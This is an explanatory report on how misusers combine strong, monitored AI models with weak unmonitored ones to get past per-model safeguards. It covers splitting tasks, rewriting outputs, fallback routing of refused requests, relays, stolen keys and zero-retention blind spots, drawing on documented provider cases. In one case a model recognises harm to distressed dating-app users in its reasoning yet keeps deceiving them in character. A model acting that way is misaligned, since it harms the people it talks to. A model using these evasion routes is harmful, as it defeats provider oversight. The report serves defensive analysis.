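# How misuse is split between strong and weak AI models, and what monitoring could catch it

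## What a single provider's safeguards see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on machines they control and let customers use them over the internet. Some customers type into a chat window, and others connect their own software through an API, which carries requests to the model and sends answers back. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests and, because every request passes through its systems, can also check what people ask for and what they get. Here, a "strong model" means a highly capable model whose provider does both.

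Many other models run without this supervision. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without sending requests to a provider. A weak unmonitored model is a less capable model that rarely refuses requests and whose use no provider reviews.

Someone who wants harmful help can combine strong and weak models. Suppose a person wants to collect donations for a flood-relief charity that does not exist. A strong model builds the charity's website, which is ordinary work. A weak model on the person's laptop then writes the appeal, with invented victims and a false promise about where the money goes. This is output laundering, which means using a weaker model to turn a strong model's acceptable outputs into something the strong model would have refused to produce. It gets past per-model safeguards (refusals, filters and monitors that judge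 only the use of the model they protect) without breaking any of them.

### The layers around a strong model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's general scheme. The developer trains the model not to fulfil harmful requests, then adds monitoring, for instance with classifiers, programs that score how likely text is to be harmful. It can also reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users and restrict people who often set off the monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists similar safeguards, including refusals, classifiers, and detection and disruption after the conversation.

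OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives a more detailed account. The innermost layer of safeguards is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The model normally works from the whole current conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole exchange can. In some of these tests, the company also supplies "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

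The next layer consists of classifiers that run while the model is answering and judge individual responses. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI reads patterns in the model's internal activity as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A two-tier monitor also scans the messages in every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

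Account review also considers repeated behavior. When an account crosses a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring systems, the company may pass it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. A series of escalating borderline questions may be significant even if one alone might not be. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It can also make the model more cautious with that customer. API accounts are harder to handle because one account may belong to a business with thousands of users. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without affecting the others.

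The widest unit is a group of accounts. To judge a group, a provider needs linkage, which is evidence that separate requests or accounts belong to the same person or organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators connected accounts through shared infrastructure and then banned them together. Stateful monitoring can automate part of this work by judging each request together with earlier ones, including those from other accounts.

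None of these layers has much to catch in the fake charity example. The strong model receives a request for a home page, an "about us" page and a donation form, which a real charity might also need. OpenAI's two-tier monitor would pass the request at the first tier because web design is neither biology nor cybersecurity, and a monitor built to catch fraud would have only the same innocuous request to go on. The account shows one customer building one website. The user may tell the weak model that the charity is invented, but that model runs on the user's laptop, so no provider receives the message. If the user instead rented the weak model from a company that reviews its traffic, and didn't mention the fraud, that company would see a fundraising letter but not the website.

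In a similar real-world case, with money at stake, Anthropic found a studio using its Claude models to play the matches on a network of dating apps advertised as fully human. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

### What removes information from view

The safeguards differ in how much record-keeping they need. A model can refuse a request without any record of the customer. Reviewing an account's past conversations is possible only if someone has kept them, and comparing accounts requires some record of who sent what.

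Providers keep these records for limited periods. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page says the company stores prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations of its rules. For some models on Google Cloud, its service for business customers, Google says it may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days, but only if classifiers first detect something suspicious. If a donor took two months to complain about the fake charity, a 55-day record of the website request would already have expired.

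OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as a promise to eligible API customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Safeguards still run during each request, but the existing ones evaluate each interaction separately, so they miss a person who probes repeatedly or coordinates several accounts.

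Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a rule, in force from 9 June 2026, that customers who previously had zero retention must let the company store their conversations for 30 days if they want to use its strongest models. The company reasons that some attacks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, and that its classifiers can detect espionage or extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

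Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn and meanwhile let eligible customers use its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models with zero data retention. Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had previewed a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity but never the content.

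The two designs differ in who learns of a problem. Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the worry is a stolen password or a rogue employee, but it presumably helps less if the customer organisation itself is misusing the model. In either design, the automated checks can connect requests over time, which is better than judging them one by one. However, they cover only the provider's own service, not the weak model on the laptop.

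Even without a privacy agreement, the way software connects to a model can prevent a provider from linking related requests. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for cases in which Astra itself oversteps a user's instructions. Some API requests carry no persistent conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them individually but not as a sequence.

A reseller relay passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, which obscures who each customer is. Anthropic traced one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. Account review is much less informative in this case, because the fake charity's website request might appear between one stranger's homework and another's translation. A ban would affect all three customers. The safety identifier would distinguish them if the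 relay supplied it honestly, but an operator hiding from the provider has little reason to do so.

Stolen API keys cause a different error, in which the provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the key's owner. An API key is a secret code that identifies the customer to bill, and anyone who holds it can use the model as that customer. Anthropic notes that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, so a key stolen from a zero-retention customer would combine both problems.

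When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the provider has no usage records to retain or attribute to a user. Banning an account also doesn't undo work already delivered. Anthropic closed the account of a developer who had used Claude to help build a state surveillance platform, but acknowledged that the finished product, which ran on local models, was unaffected.

### Three forms of output laundering

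Splitting means dividing one harmful project into requests that each look acceptable. In the charity example, the strong model might produce the website, a donation form and a thank-you note, while the weak model writes the false appeal and puts everything together. People can also split a project within a single model. OpenAI includes this in its threat model for cybersecurity, where a user may combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". A provider that receives all the pieces has a chance of finding them in its own records, but it doesn't see the requests that go to a model run elsewhere.

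The weak model can also rewrite a finished piece of work. For example, a user asks the strong model for a clearly labelled sample appeal from an imaginary charity, then has the weak model replace the placeholders with invented victims. The strong model's provider sees something that could be an exercise from a fundraising course. For as long as the provider keeps records, it also has a text that resembles the published fraud. That might help an investigator afterwards, but it gives the provider little reason to intervene at the time.

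In fallback routing, the user asks the strong model outright for a fundraising letter for a charity that does not exist, is refused, and sends the same request to a more permissive model. Software can make the switch automatically, and Anthropic found a research platform whose developers had built in this feature. Fallback routing counts as output laundering when the strong model's permitted work, such as the website, goes into the same project. The strong model's provider learns more from this form than from the other two, because the refused request states the purpose. The provider can act on the account, but it does not learn whether another model wrote the letter. The user also has to accept the weaker model's quality on the refused part, which is probably a minor obstacle for a fundraising letter but could be a serious one for difficult technical work.

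### Jailbreaks and ordinary use of several models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training so that the same model gives harmful help. Providers have become better at resisting jailbreaks. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, OpenAI measured a successful refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra, compared with 59.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the classifiers that normally run alongside the model. OpenAI had also built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. The test measures how often a strong model refuses forbidden requests. Someone who launders outputs by splitting or rewriting never has to send the strong model such a request, so a better score would not stop the fake charity from getting its website.

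Using several models is also normal. A business may send routine jobs to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or have one model check another's work. Providers do some of this switching themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, observed that a very broad range of biology questions put to Fable 5 are passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic owns both models and chooses the substitute. A misuser who does fallback routing, by contrast, picks the second model because it is more permissive, and the strong model's provider may never learn of the switch.

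A user who looks for a more permissive model may have an innocent reason, because strong models refuse some harmless requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risk, put a set of biology questions to Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the questions SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. The newer model was therefore more likely to turn away a biologist with a legitimate question, who might reasonably have tried another model. These are test questions, so the figures do not show how often real customers are mistakenly refused.

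## Why acceptable answers can add up to a harmful result

A weak model could build a passable website for the fake charity, so the strong model adds little beyond convenience. Output laundering matters more when the innocent part of a project is hard. Suppose a fraudster wants to run a fake investment firm instead. To keep victims paying in, the firm needs a customer portal with live market prices, account statements that add up, and help pages in a dozen languages. An honest broker needs the same things, and building them well takes much more skill than writing the lies about where the money goes.

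The argument that per-model safeguards miss such projects has four premises:

1. Some harmful projects contain parts that are difficult but innocent, like the portal.
2. A strong model rightly helps with those parts, because nearly everyone who asks for them has an honest purpose.
3. A weaker model, or the user, can do the rest.
4. The strong model's help makes a real difference, so that without it the user would fail or do noticeably worse.

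If all four are true, testing each model alone understates the risk. Someone who tests the strong model by asking for the whole fraud gets a refusal. Someone who tests the weak model gets a willing but clumsy attempt. Both results look reassuring, but neither test covers a person who uses both models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides early experimental support for this argument. On one task, a pair of models succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with at most about 3% for either model alone.

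### Calculating uplift

Uplift is how much more a user achieves with a model's help than with the best alternative available. For a pair of models, a simple version is:

uplift = success rate of the combination − the higher of the two models' success rates alone

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that success at building the portal doesn't affect the chance of success at the rest of the investment fraud. The weak model builds a convincing portal 20% of the time and manages the rest 50% of the time, so on its own it completes 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of attempts. The strong model builds the portal 80% of the time but nearly always refuses the rest, so on its own it completes perhaps 2%. A user who takes the portal from the strong model and the rest from the weak one succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of attempts, an uplift of 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points over the weak model alone.

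A tester who knew only the 2% and 10% success rates could not have predicted the 40%, because the result depends on which part of the task each model fails at, and an overall success rate doesn't show that.

### Leakage through permitted answers

The fraudster takes finished work from the strong model. Another user may instead want knowledge, and piece together a forbidden answer from permitted ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) models this mathematically. It distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to force a model to produce a forbidden output and either succeeds or fails, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to learn a forbidden answer and can make partial progress. A filter that catches every forbidden output stops the security adversary but may not hinder the inferential one.

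They measure progress by how strongly the user believes the correct answer before and after the exchange. If the user gives it probability p beforehand and p′ afterwards, the leakage is:

p′ × log(p′ / p)

A user guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of picking the answer the provider wants to withhold. If some harmless-looking background answers raise that to 75%, the leakage is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82 using natural logarithms. The p′ at the front stops the formula from giving too much weight to tiny probabilities. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the second leaves the user almost as ignorant as before. The formula gives 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

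A defence against inferential adversaries has to limit the expected leakage in the worst case, whatever the user already believes and whichever questions they choose. Only a shift in the user's beliefs towards forbidden answers counts as leakage, so the defence has not failed if the user becomes certain of a harmless mistake.

A safeguard that judges each answer separately can still let a harmful amount of information through over many answers. Suppose it keeps the leakage from each answer below some small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage over k answers is then at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed limit for a hundred answers is 1.0 or higher, which is more than the 0.82 that took the user from guessing to fairly confident. Actual leakage is often lower, because real answers often repeat each other. The dependence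 term is needed because some answers are informative only together. For example, if one answer gives a random number and another gives the same number plus the code to a safe, neither is useful alone, but subtracting the first from the second gives the code.

Ignoring the extra term, the provider would have to limit each answer to 0.001 to guarantee a total of at most 0.1 over a hundred questions. It would also need to know that the user will stop at a hundred, which is difficult if the user has several accounts.

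#### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe one defence that meets such a limit. The system returns the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. That probability is the limit, ε, divided by the worst-case leakage of a single answer, or 1 if the worst case is below ε. If the worst case is 0.05 and the limit is 0.01, users get a real answer one time in five. Because the system can't distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, its expected usefulness to an honest user also falls to a fifth. With a stricter limit of 0.001, it falls to a fiftieth.

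Glukhov and colleagues also derive an upper bound on what an honest user can learn under any mechanism that meets the limit, including filters more sophisticated than blanking out answers at random. The bound is low when the honest user and the misuser want the same knowledge, as a toxicologist and a poisoner might. It can be higher if the useful knowledge is separate from the harmful knowledge, or if the answers lead the misuser towards a harmless conclusion. The trade-off is therefore worst for dual-use subjects and may hardly matter for requests such as help with a poem.

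The proofs depend on quantities that no provider can calculate. They require a list of forbidden answers, assumptions about what users already believe, and a search over every possible set of questions, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge gets harder as the number of questions grows. They also assume that the safeguard is applied to the question and answer without regard to who is asking. A provider that checks credentials and gives toxicologists fuller answers can avoid part of the trade-off, which is presumably one attraction of reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users. Finally, the theory measures what a user learns, so it fits a question about biology better than a request for software. The investment fraudster, for example, can use the portal without learning anything from it.

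Some experimental evidence suggests that permitted answers can leak information a model is meant to withhold. In a test on hazardous biology and chemistry questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that a small model became more confident in the correct answers after using a larger model's permitted answers. In a different setting, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model which correctly refuses to reveal a secret still gives away some information about it in its harmless outputs.

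Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to the history of data privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise records by deleting names, but researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details, often with help from a second dataset. One response was differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that no single person's data can change a published result by much. The comparison explains why checking items one at a time fails. The remedy may transfer less well, because small errors that leave a population statistic useful may ruin a dose or a line of code.

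### How well the premises hold

The first premise is false for some projects, because the hard step is itself the harmful one. One example comes from a cybersecurity assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The most cyber-capable models, tested with some safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average. A user whose weak model fails at that step gets no help from a strong model that refuses it.

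But whether a step is harmful can depend on who wants it done. Security teams also build attacks, to test their own systems. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another Chinese open-weight model refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten attack-building tasks that came without a malicious explanation. A strong model's provider also has to decide which requests to refuse, and wherever it draws the line, it will permit some difficult work that a misuser wants.

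#### Putting the parts together

The third premise is that the remaining work is manageable. The strong model's portal doesn't help much if the user can't run the rest of the fraud. If the weak model's two success rates in the invented example were swapped, it would build the portal 50% of the time but manage the rest only 20% of the time. It would still complete 10% of attempts on its own, but the combination would complete only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, so the uplift would be 6 points instead of 30.

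There is some evidence that weaker models struggle most with long projects. One of UK AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models (those available only through their developers' own services) from four months earlier. On the long simulation, it got only as far as one from nearly seven months earlier.

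UK AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The models also worked alone. In a real case a patient person could coordinate the work, and professional fraudsters presumably already know how. The objection that someone still has to assemble the parts seems more convincing for a novice, who may not recognise that one of them is wrong. Refusals are less of an obstacle, because both UK AISI and CAISI point out that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can remove its refusal training.

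#### Help that is available elsewhere

The fourth premise fails if the user could have got the innocent part elsewhere. For example, a fraudster could hire a freelance programmer who believes the investment firm is real. If the freelancer builds a good portal 60% of the time, the freelancer and the weak model together complete 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of attempts. The strong model's uplift over that alternative is 10 points. The simple formula compares the combination only with each model alone, so it overstates uplift whenever a person, a textbook or a ready-made program would have done nearly as well.

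*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that web searches and permissive open-weight models already suffice for most of the tasks in many safety tests, which makes those tests weak evidence on this point. In technical fields, the alternatives to a strong model may be much worse. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025, models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60% and were getting better at helping with laboratory work in real time. Few people have access to a human expert who will answer at any hour without asking why. The 60% figure supports the fourth premise but doesn't show how large the uplift is, because answering questions well is not the same as completing a project.

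A provider could also argue that its model makes no difference because a fraudster could use a competitor's instead. If three companies offer equally strong models and one company's model stops building portals, the fraudster switches to another and still succeeds 40% of the time. Each company could truthfully make this argument, even though the three models together account for the whole uplift. The argument is a better reason for the companies to act together than for none of them to act.

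#### What refusing more would cost

A strong model could refuse more requests to keep acceptable answers from adding up to harm, but this would usually turn away many more honest users than malicious ones. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a trading portal comes from a fraudster. Refusing all of them would stop that person, at least until they tried a competitor, but it would also turn away 9,999 honest customers. For ordinary software, translation or web design, blanket refusal therefore seems to do much more harm than good. The balance might be different for a rare request that could contribute to mass deaths, where even a small chance of misuse matters and few people have a legitimate need.

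It could also push legitimate users towards models that nobody monitors. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree about whether to release such models at all, but once the models are available, both defenders and attackers can use them when a strong model refuses to help.

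### How long the strong model's advantage lasts

The uplift from a strong model also changes as weak models improve. Suppose the weak model in the first calculation improves until it can build the portal 70% of the time. It then completes 35% of attempts on its own, and the uplift from adding the strong model drops from 30 points to 5. Victims are worse off, because the fraud now succeeds more often without the strong model, and safeguards on the strong model can do little to prevent it.

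Output laundering may be a temporary problem that disappears as open-weight models catch up. Their lag behind the best closed models gives a rough idea of whether it will. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

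The lag has not been shrinking steadily towards zero. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, each measured on the day the model's weights came out. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch counts an open-weight model as caught up if it is not significantly worse than the older closed model. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

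Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed when Raschka measured again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate of open models, puts the typical lag at about 4.4 months and says the gap "resets every release cycle". In output laundering, open-weight models therefore gradually become able to do a given piece of innocent work, while new strong models become able to do harder pieces. The fake charity no longer needs a strong model, but another project that was too difficult for any model last year might now be possible with one.

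Several measurements suggest a longer lag for open models than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points (75% against 87%) on a well-known public set of software problems, and by 19 points (42% against 61%) on a test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI also placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A misuser's project is unlikely to resemble a public benchmark, so the longer estimates may be more relevant.

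Epoch AI says its figure may also be too low because companies keep some of their best models private. This matters when comparing laboratories, but it matters less here because a misuser can't get innocent work from a model that isn't available to the public.

Hardware also matters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips, which are more powerful than a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Someone who wants to run everything on a home computer may therefore need the strong model's help for longer than someone willing to rent a server.

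A lag in months doesn't show how much more the strong model can do. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind on cybersecurity by mid-2026, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had ever measured. After those jumps, a lag of a few months meant a larger difference in ability than before. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the new leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, at about the level closed models had reached half a year earlier. The difference from UK AISI's estimate may come from the tests used, so it isn't good evidence that the gap had started growing again.

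A restricted model's lead in a particular capability is temporary. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind and had been released without meaningful safeguards. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could shorten such delays. UK AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders. In this case, defenders used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to anything similar.

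## Documented cases of misuse across several models

Jones and colleagues combined models in an experiment, but most evidence about real users comes from companies' threat reports, which describe accounts the company has investigated and usually closed. The most detailed is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases range from espionage to fake dating apps, and in several, people used more than one AI model.

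### A platform that rerouted refused requests

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, could have led to better treatments but could also have made a disease more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so the safeguard worked in a narrow sense, but the combination of the subject and the institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate.

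The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. They worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so the platform disguised the origin of its traffic. It also used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of the requests. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and accounts with false identities. Anthropic found that they had built a fallback mechanism that sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests Claude would refuse.

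Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind them, and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, development of the platform had resumed through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

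The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models, so Anthropic would no longer see the requests Claude had been refusing. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude's involvement presumably helped Anthropic learn of the change. Developers who wrote the same code by hand, or with an open-weight model, would not have left that evidence.

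The case is good evidence that somebody built a fallback system, kept it running after a ban and had customers for it. It probably also counts as output laundering, because Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research. The evidence of harm is weaker. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. Anthropic also doesn't report what the competitor's model told them, which its own records would not contain.

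*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a simpler switch, recorded in prompt logs that AI coding tools left on attackers' own machines. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected the logs. One attacker abandoned a model with restrictions and moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Talos could follow the whole sequence because it had the attacker's logs. The first model's provider would probably have seen only a customer who met resistance and stopped.

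### A user confined to weaker models

A user whose request is refused can also turn to a weaker model from the same company. Also in May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported country had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The research could have helped identify a natural threat early, but could also have produced dangerous knowledge or a laboratory accident. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so every exchange took place on models from its weakest class, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired that model, Haiku 4.5.

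These models helped with reading the literature, planning studies, analysing data and editing. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was mostly clerical and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given. If so, the researcher lost most of the benefit by switching to a weaker model, because the stronger models refused the difficult part of the work as well as the openly harmful part. The argument about output laundering suggests that safeguards often can't achieve this.

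The estimate is based on the conversations and on what Anthropic knows about the two models, which it considers incapable of expert-level biology, not on laboratory results. The researcher might also have put the blocked questions to another company's model, as the platform did for its customers, and Anthropic would not have seen that. The outcome depended partly on luck, because both weak models belonged to Anthropic and its investigators could therefore find the conversations.

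### Projects in separate pieces

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that criminals in the Talos logs commonly divided their projects across sessions and files. According to Biasini, they rarely needed sophisticated techniques to get help, whichever model or platform they used.

Anthropic found the same weakness in the case of an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so the size of the difference is unknown.

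Some misuse already consists of separate tasks before anyone tries to hide it. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Internal briefings, which Claude also helped to write, described the aim as getting around European trade controls. Each request seemed mundane by itself, Anthropic notes, and honest purchasing departments send much the same emails.

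The Talos logs also show that lack of skill limits what users can put together but doesn't prevent all damage. Novices ended up with programs that technically worked but that they couldn't improve, while skilled attackers built what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities". Still, one inexperienced attacker eventually controlled nearly 2,000 television devices, according to Mascellino. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool.

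The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), as quoted by Gizmodo, reports that attackers have begun to use AI at "multiple stages of an attack lifecycle", where they had previously typed individual prompts. In November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly deploying systems in which several AI agents share the work. Attackers can easily assign different stages to different models in such a system, but the agents may also all run on the same model, so the trend by itself is not evidence of output laundering.

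### Different models in different roles

The clearest published account of one operation using several AI providers at once is that of the dating-app network. A studio based in China ran the network, which had more than 20 apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time. Users paid to refill a limited message allowance, so longer conversations could earn the studio more money.

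Claude played the personas. The studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed, about one for every three personas, so that someone could take a video call when a user became suspicious. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to send, rated the attractiveness of faces, and checked photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made pictures for the profiles.

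The image model's provider would have seen requests for portraits, and the small model's provider would have seen short flirtatious replies, neither of which is a sign of fraud. Claude's conversations contained the most troubling material, because some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but kept replying in character.

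Unlike in output laundering, the strong model did the deceiving itself here. The studio seems to have picked the other models for ability or cost. Claude doesn't generate images, for example, and a small model is a cheap way to suggest one-line replies. In another of Anthropic's cases, a man in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake political news and at least 1,500 descriptions of pictures to accompany it. He probably took the descriptions to other companies' models because Claude could not make the pictures. Anthropic banned 29 of his accounts.

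The surveillance platform in Mali is closer to the pattern in which a strong model builds a system and a local model runs it. One subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile operators, and a language model on the agency's premises can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component.

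Anthropic doesn't say that Claude refused to write the dossiers, so the agency may have chosen a local model for some other reason than to avoid refusals. An intelligence service has an obvious reason to keep such data on its own machines. But another case suggests that Claude might well have built a tool for a task it would refuse to do itself. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies asked Claude to profile people and to write surveillance software. It refused the explicit profiling requests but fulfilled many of the software requests.

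A Chinese defence researcher combined models in a similar way. The researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets to jam or attack, then connected the software to a model running on an internal network.

### Relays and stolen keys

Many of these users reached Claude indirectly. The dating studio and the developers of the research platform both relied on resellers to obtain and rotate access. The relay described earlier, which had more than a dozen customers, was apparently part of a larger business, since Anthropic traced its logins to equipment shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. One customer used the relay to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for dual-use biology research, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

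That customer had access to Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the ones the classifiers had limited the other researcher to. The classifiers didn't block the application because its stated aim was acceptable. The two cases suggest that safeguards push people towards weaker models only in the subjects they cover. Outside those subjects, a person with a relay account can get a strong model's full help.

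Other operations ran for weeks on stolen API keys. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another criminal broke into one company's testing system and obtained keys for several AI providers at once. Someone with those keys could switch between strong models, and each provider's records would show only the victim's account.

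This access is also bought and sold. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises Google's September finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Prices may have risen because demand grew or because providers made stolen accounts harder to obtain. In one intrusion, the attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services in the victim's cloud account, where the victim would pay for them.

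People who buy model access from resellers can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A misuser may therefore think a strong model did the hard part of a project when a weaker one did it.

### Distillation

The operations described so far gave the user a finished piece of work or a conversation. Distillation produces something more general, a new model that gains some of the strong model's ability by training on its answers. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, people who never had an account with the strong model's provider can use that ability for their own purposes.

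Most distillation isn't output laundering when it takes place, because the developer need not have a harmful project in mind. But it can supply a better weak model to someone who does have one. Researchers also use distillation legitimately, to make small models from large ones. Anthropic objects to campaigns that copy a model's abilities covertly and without permission, usually through fake accounts.

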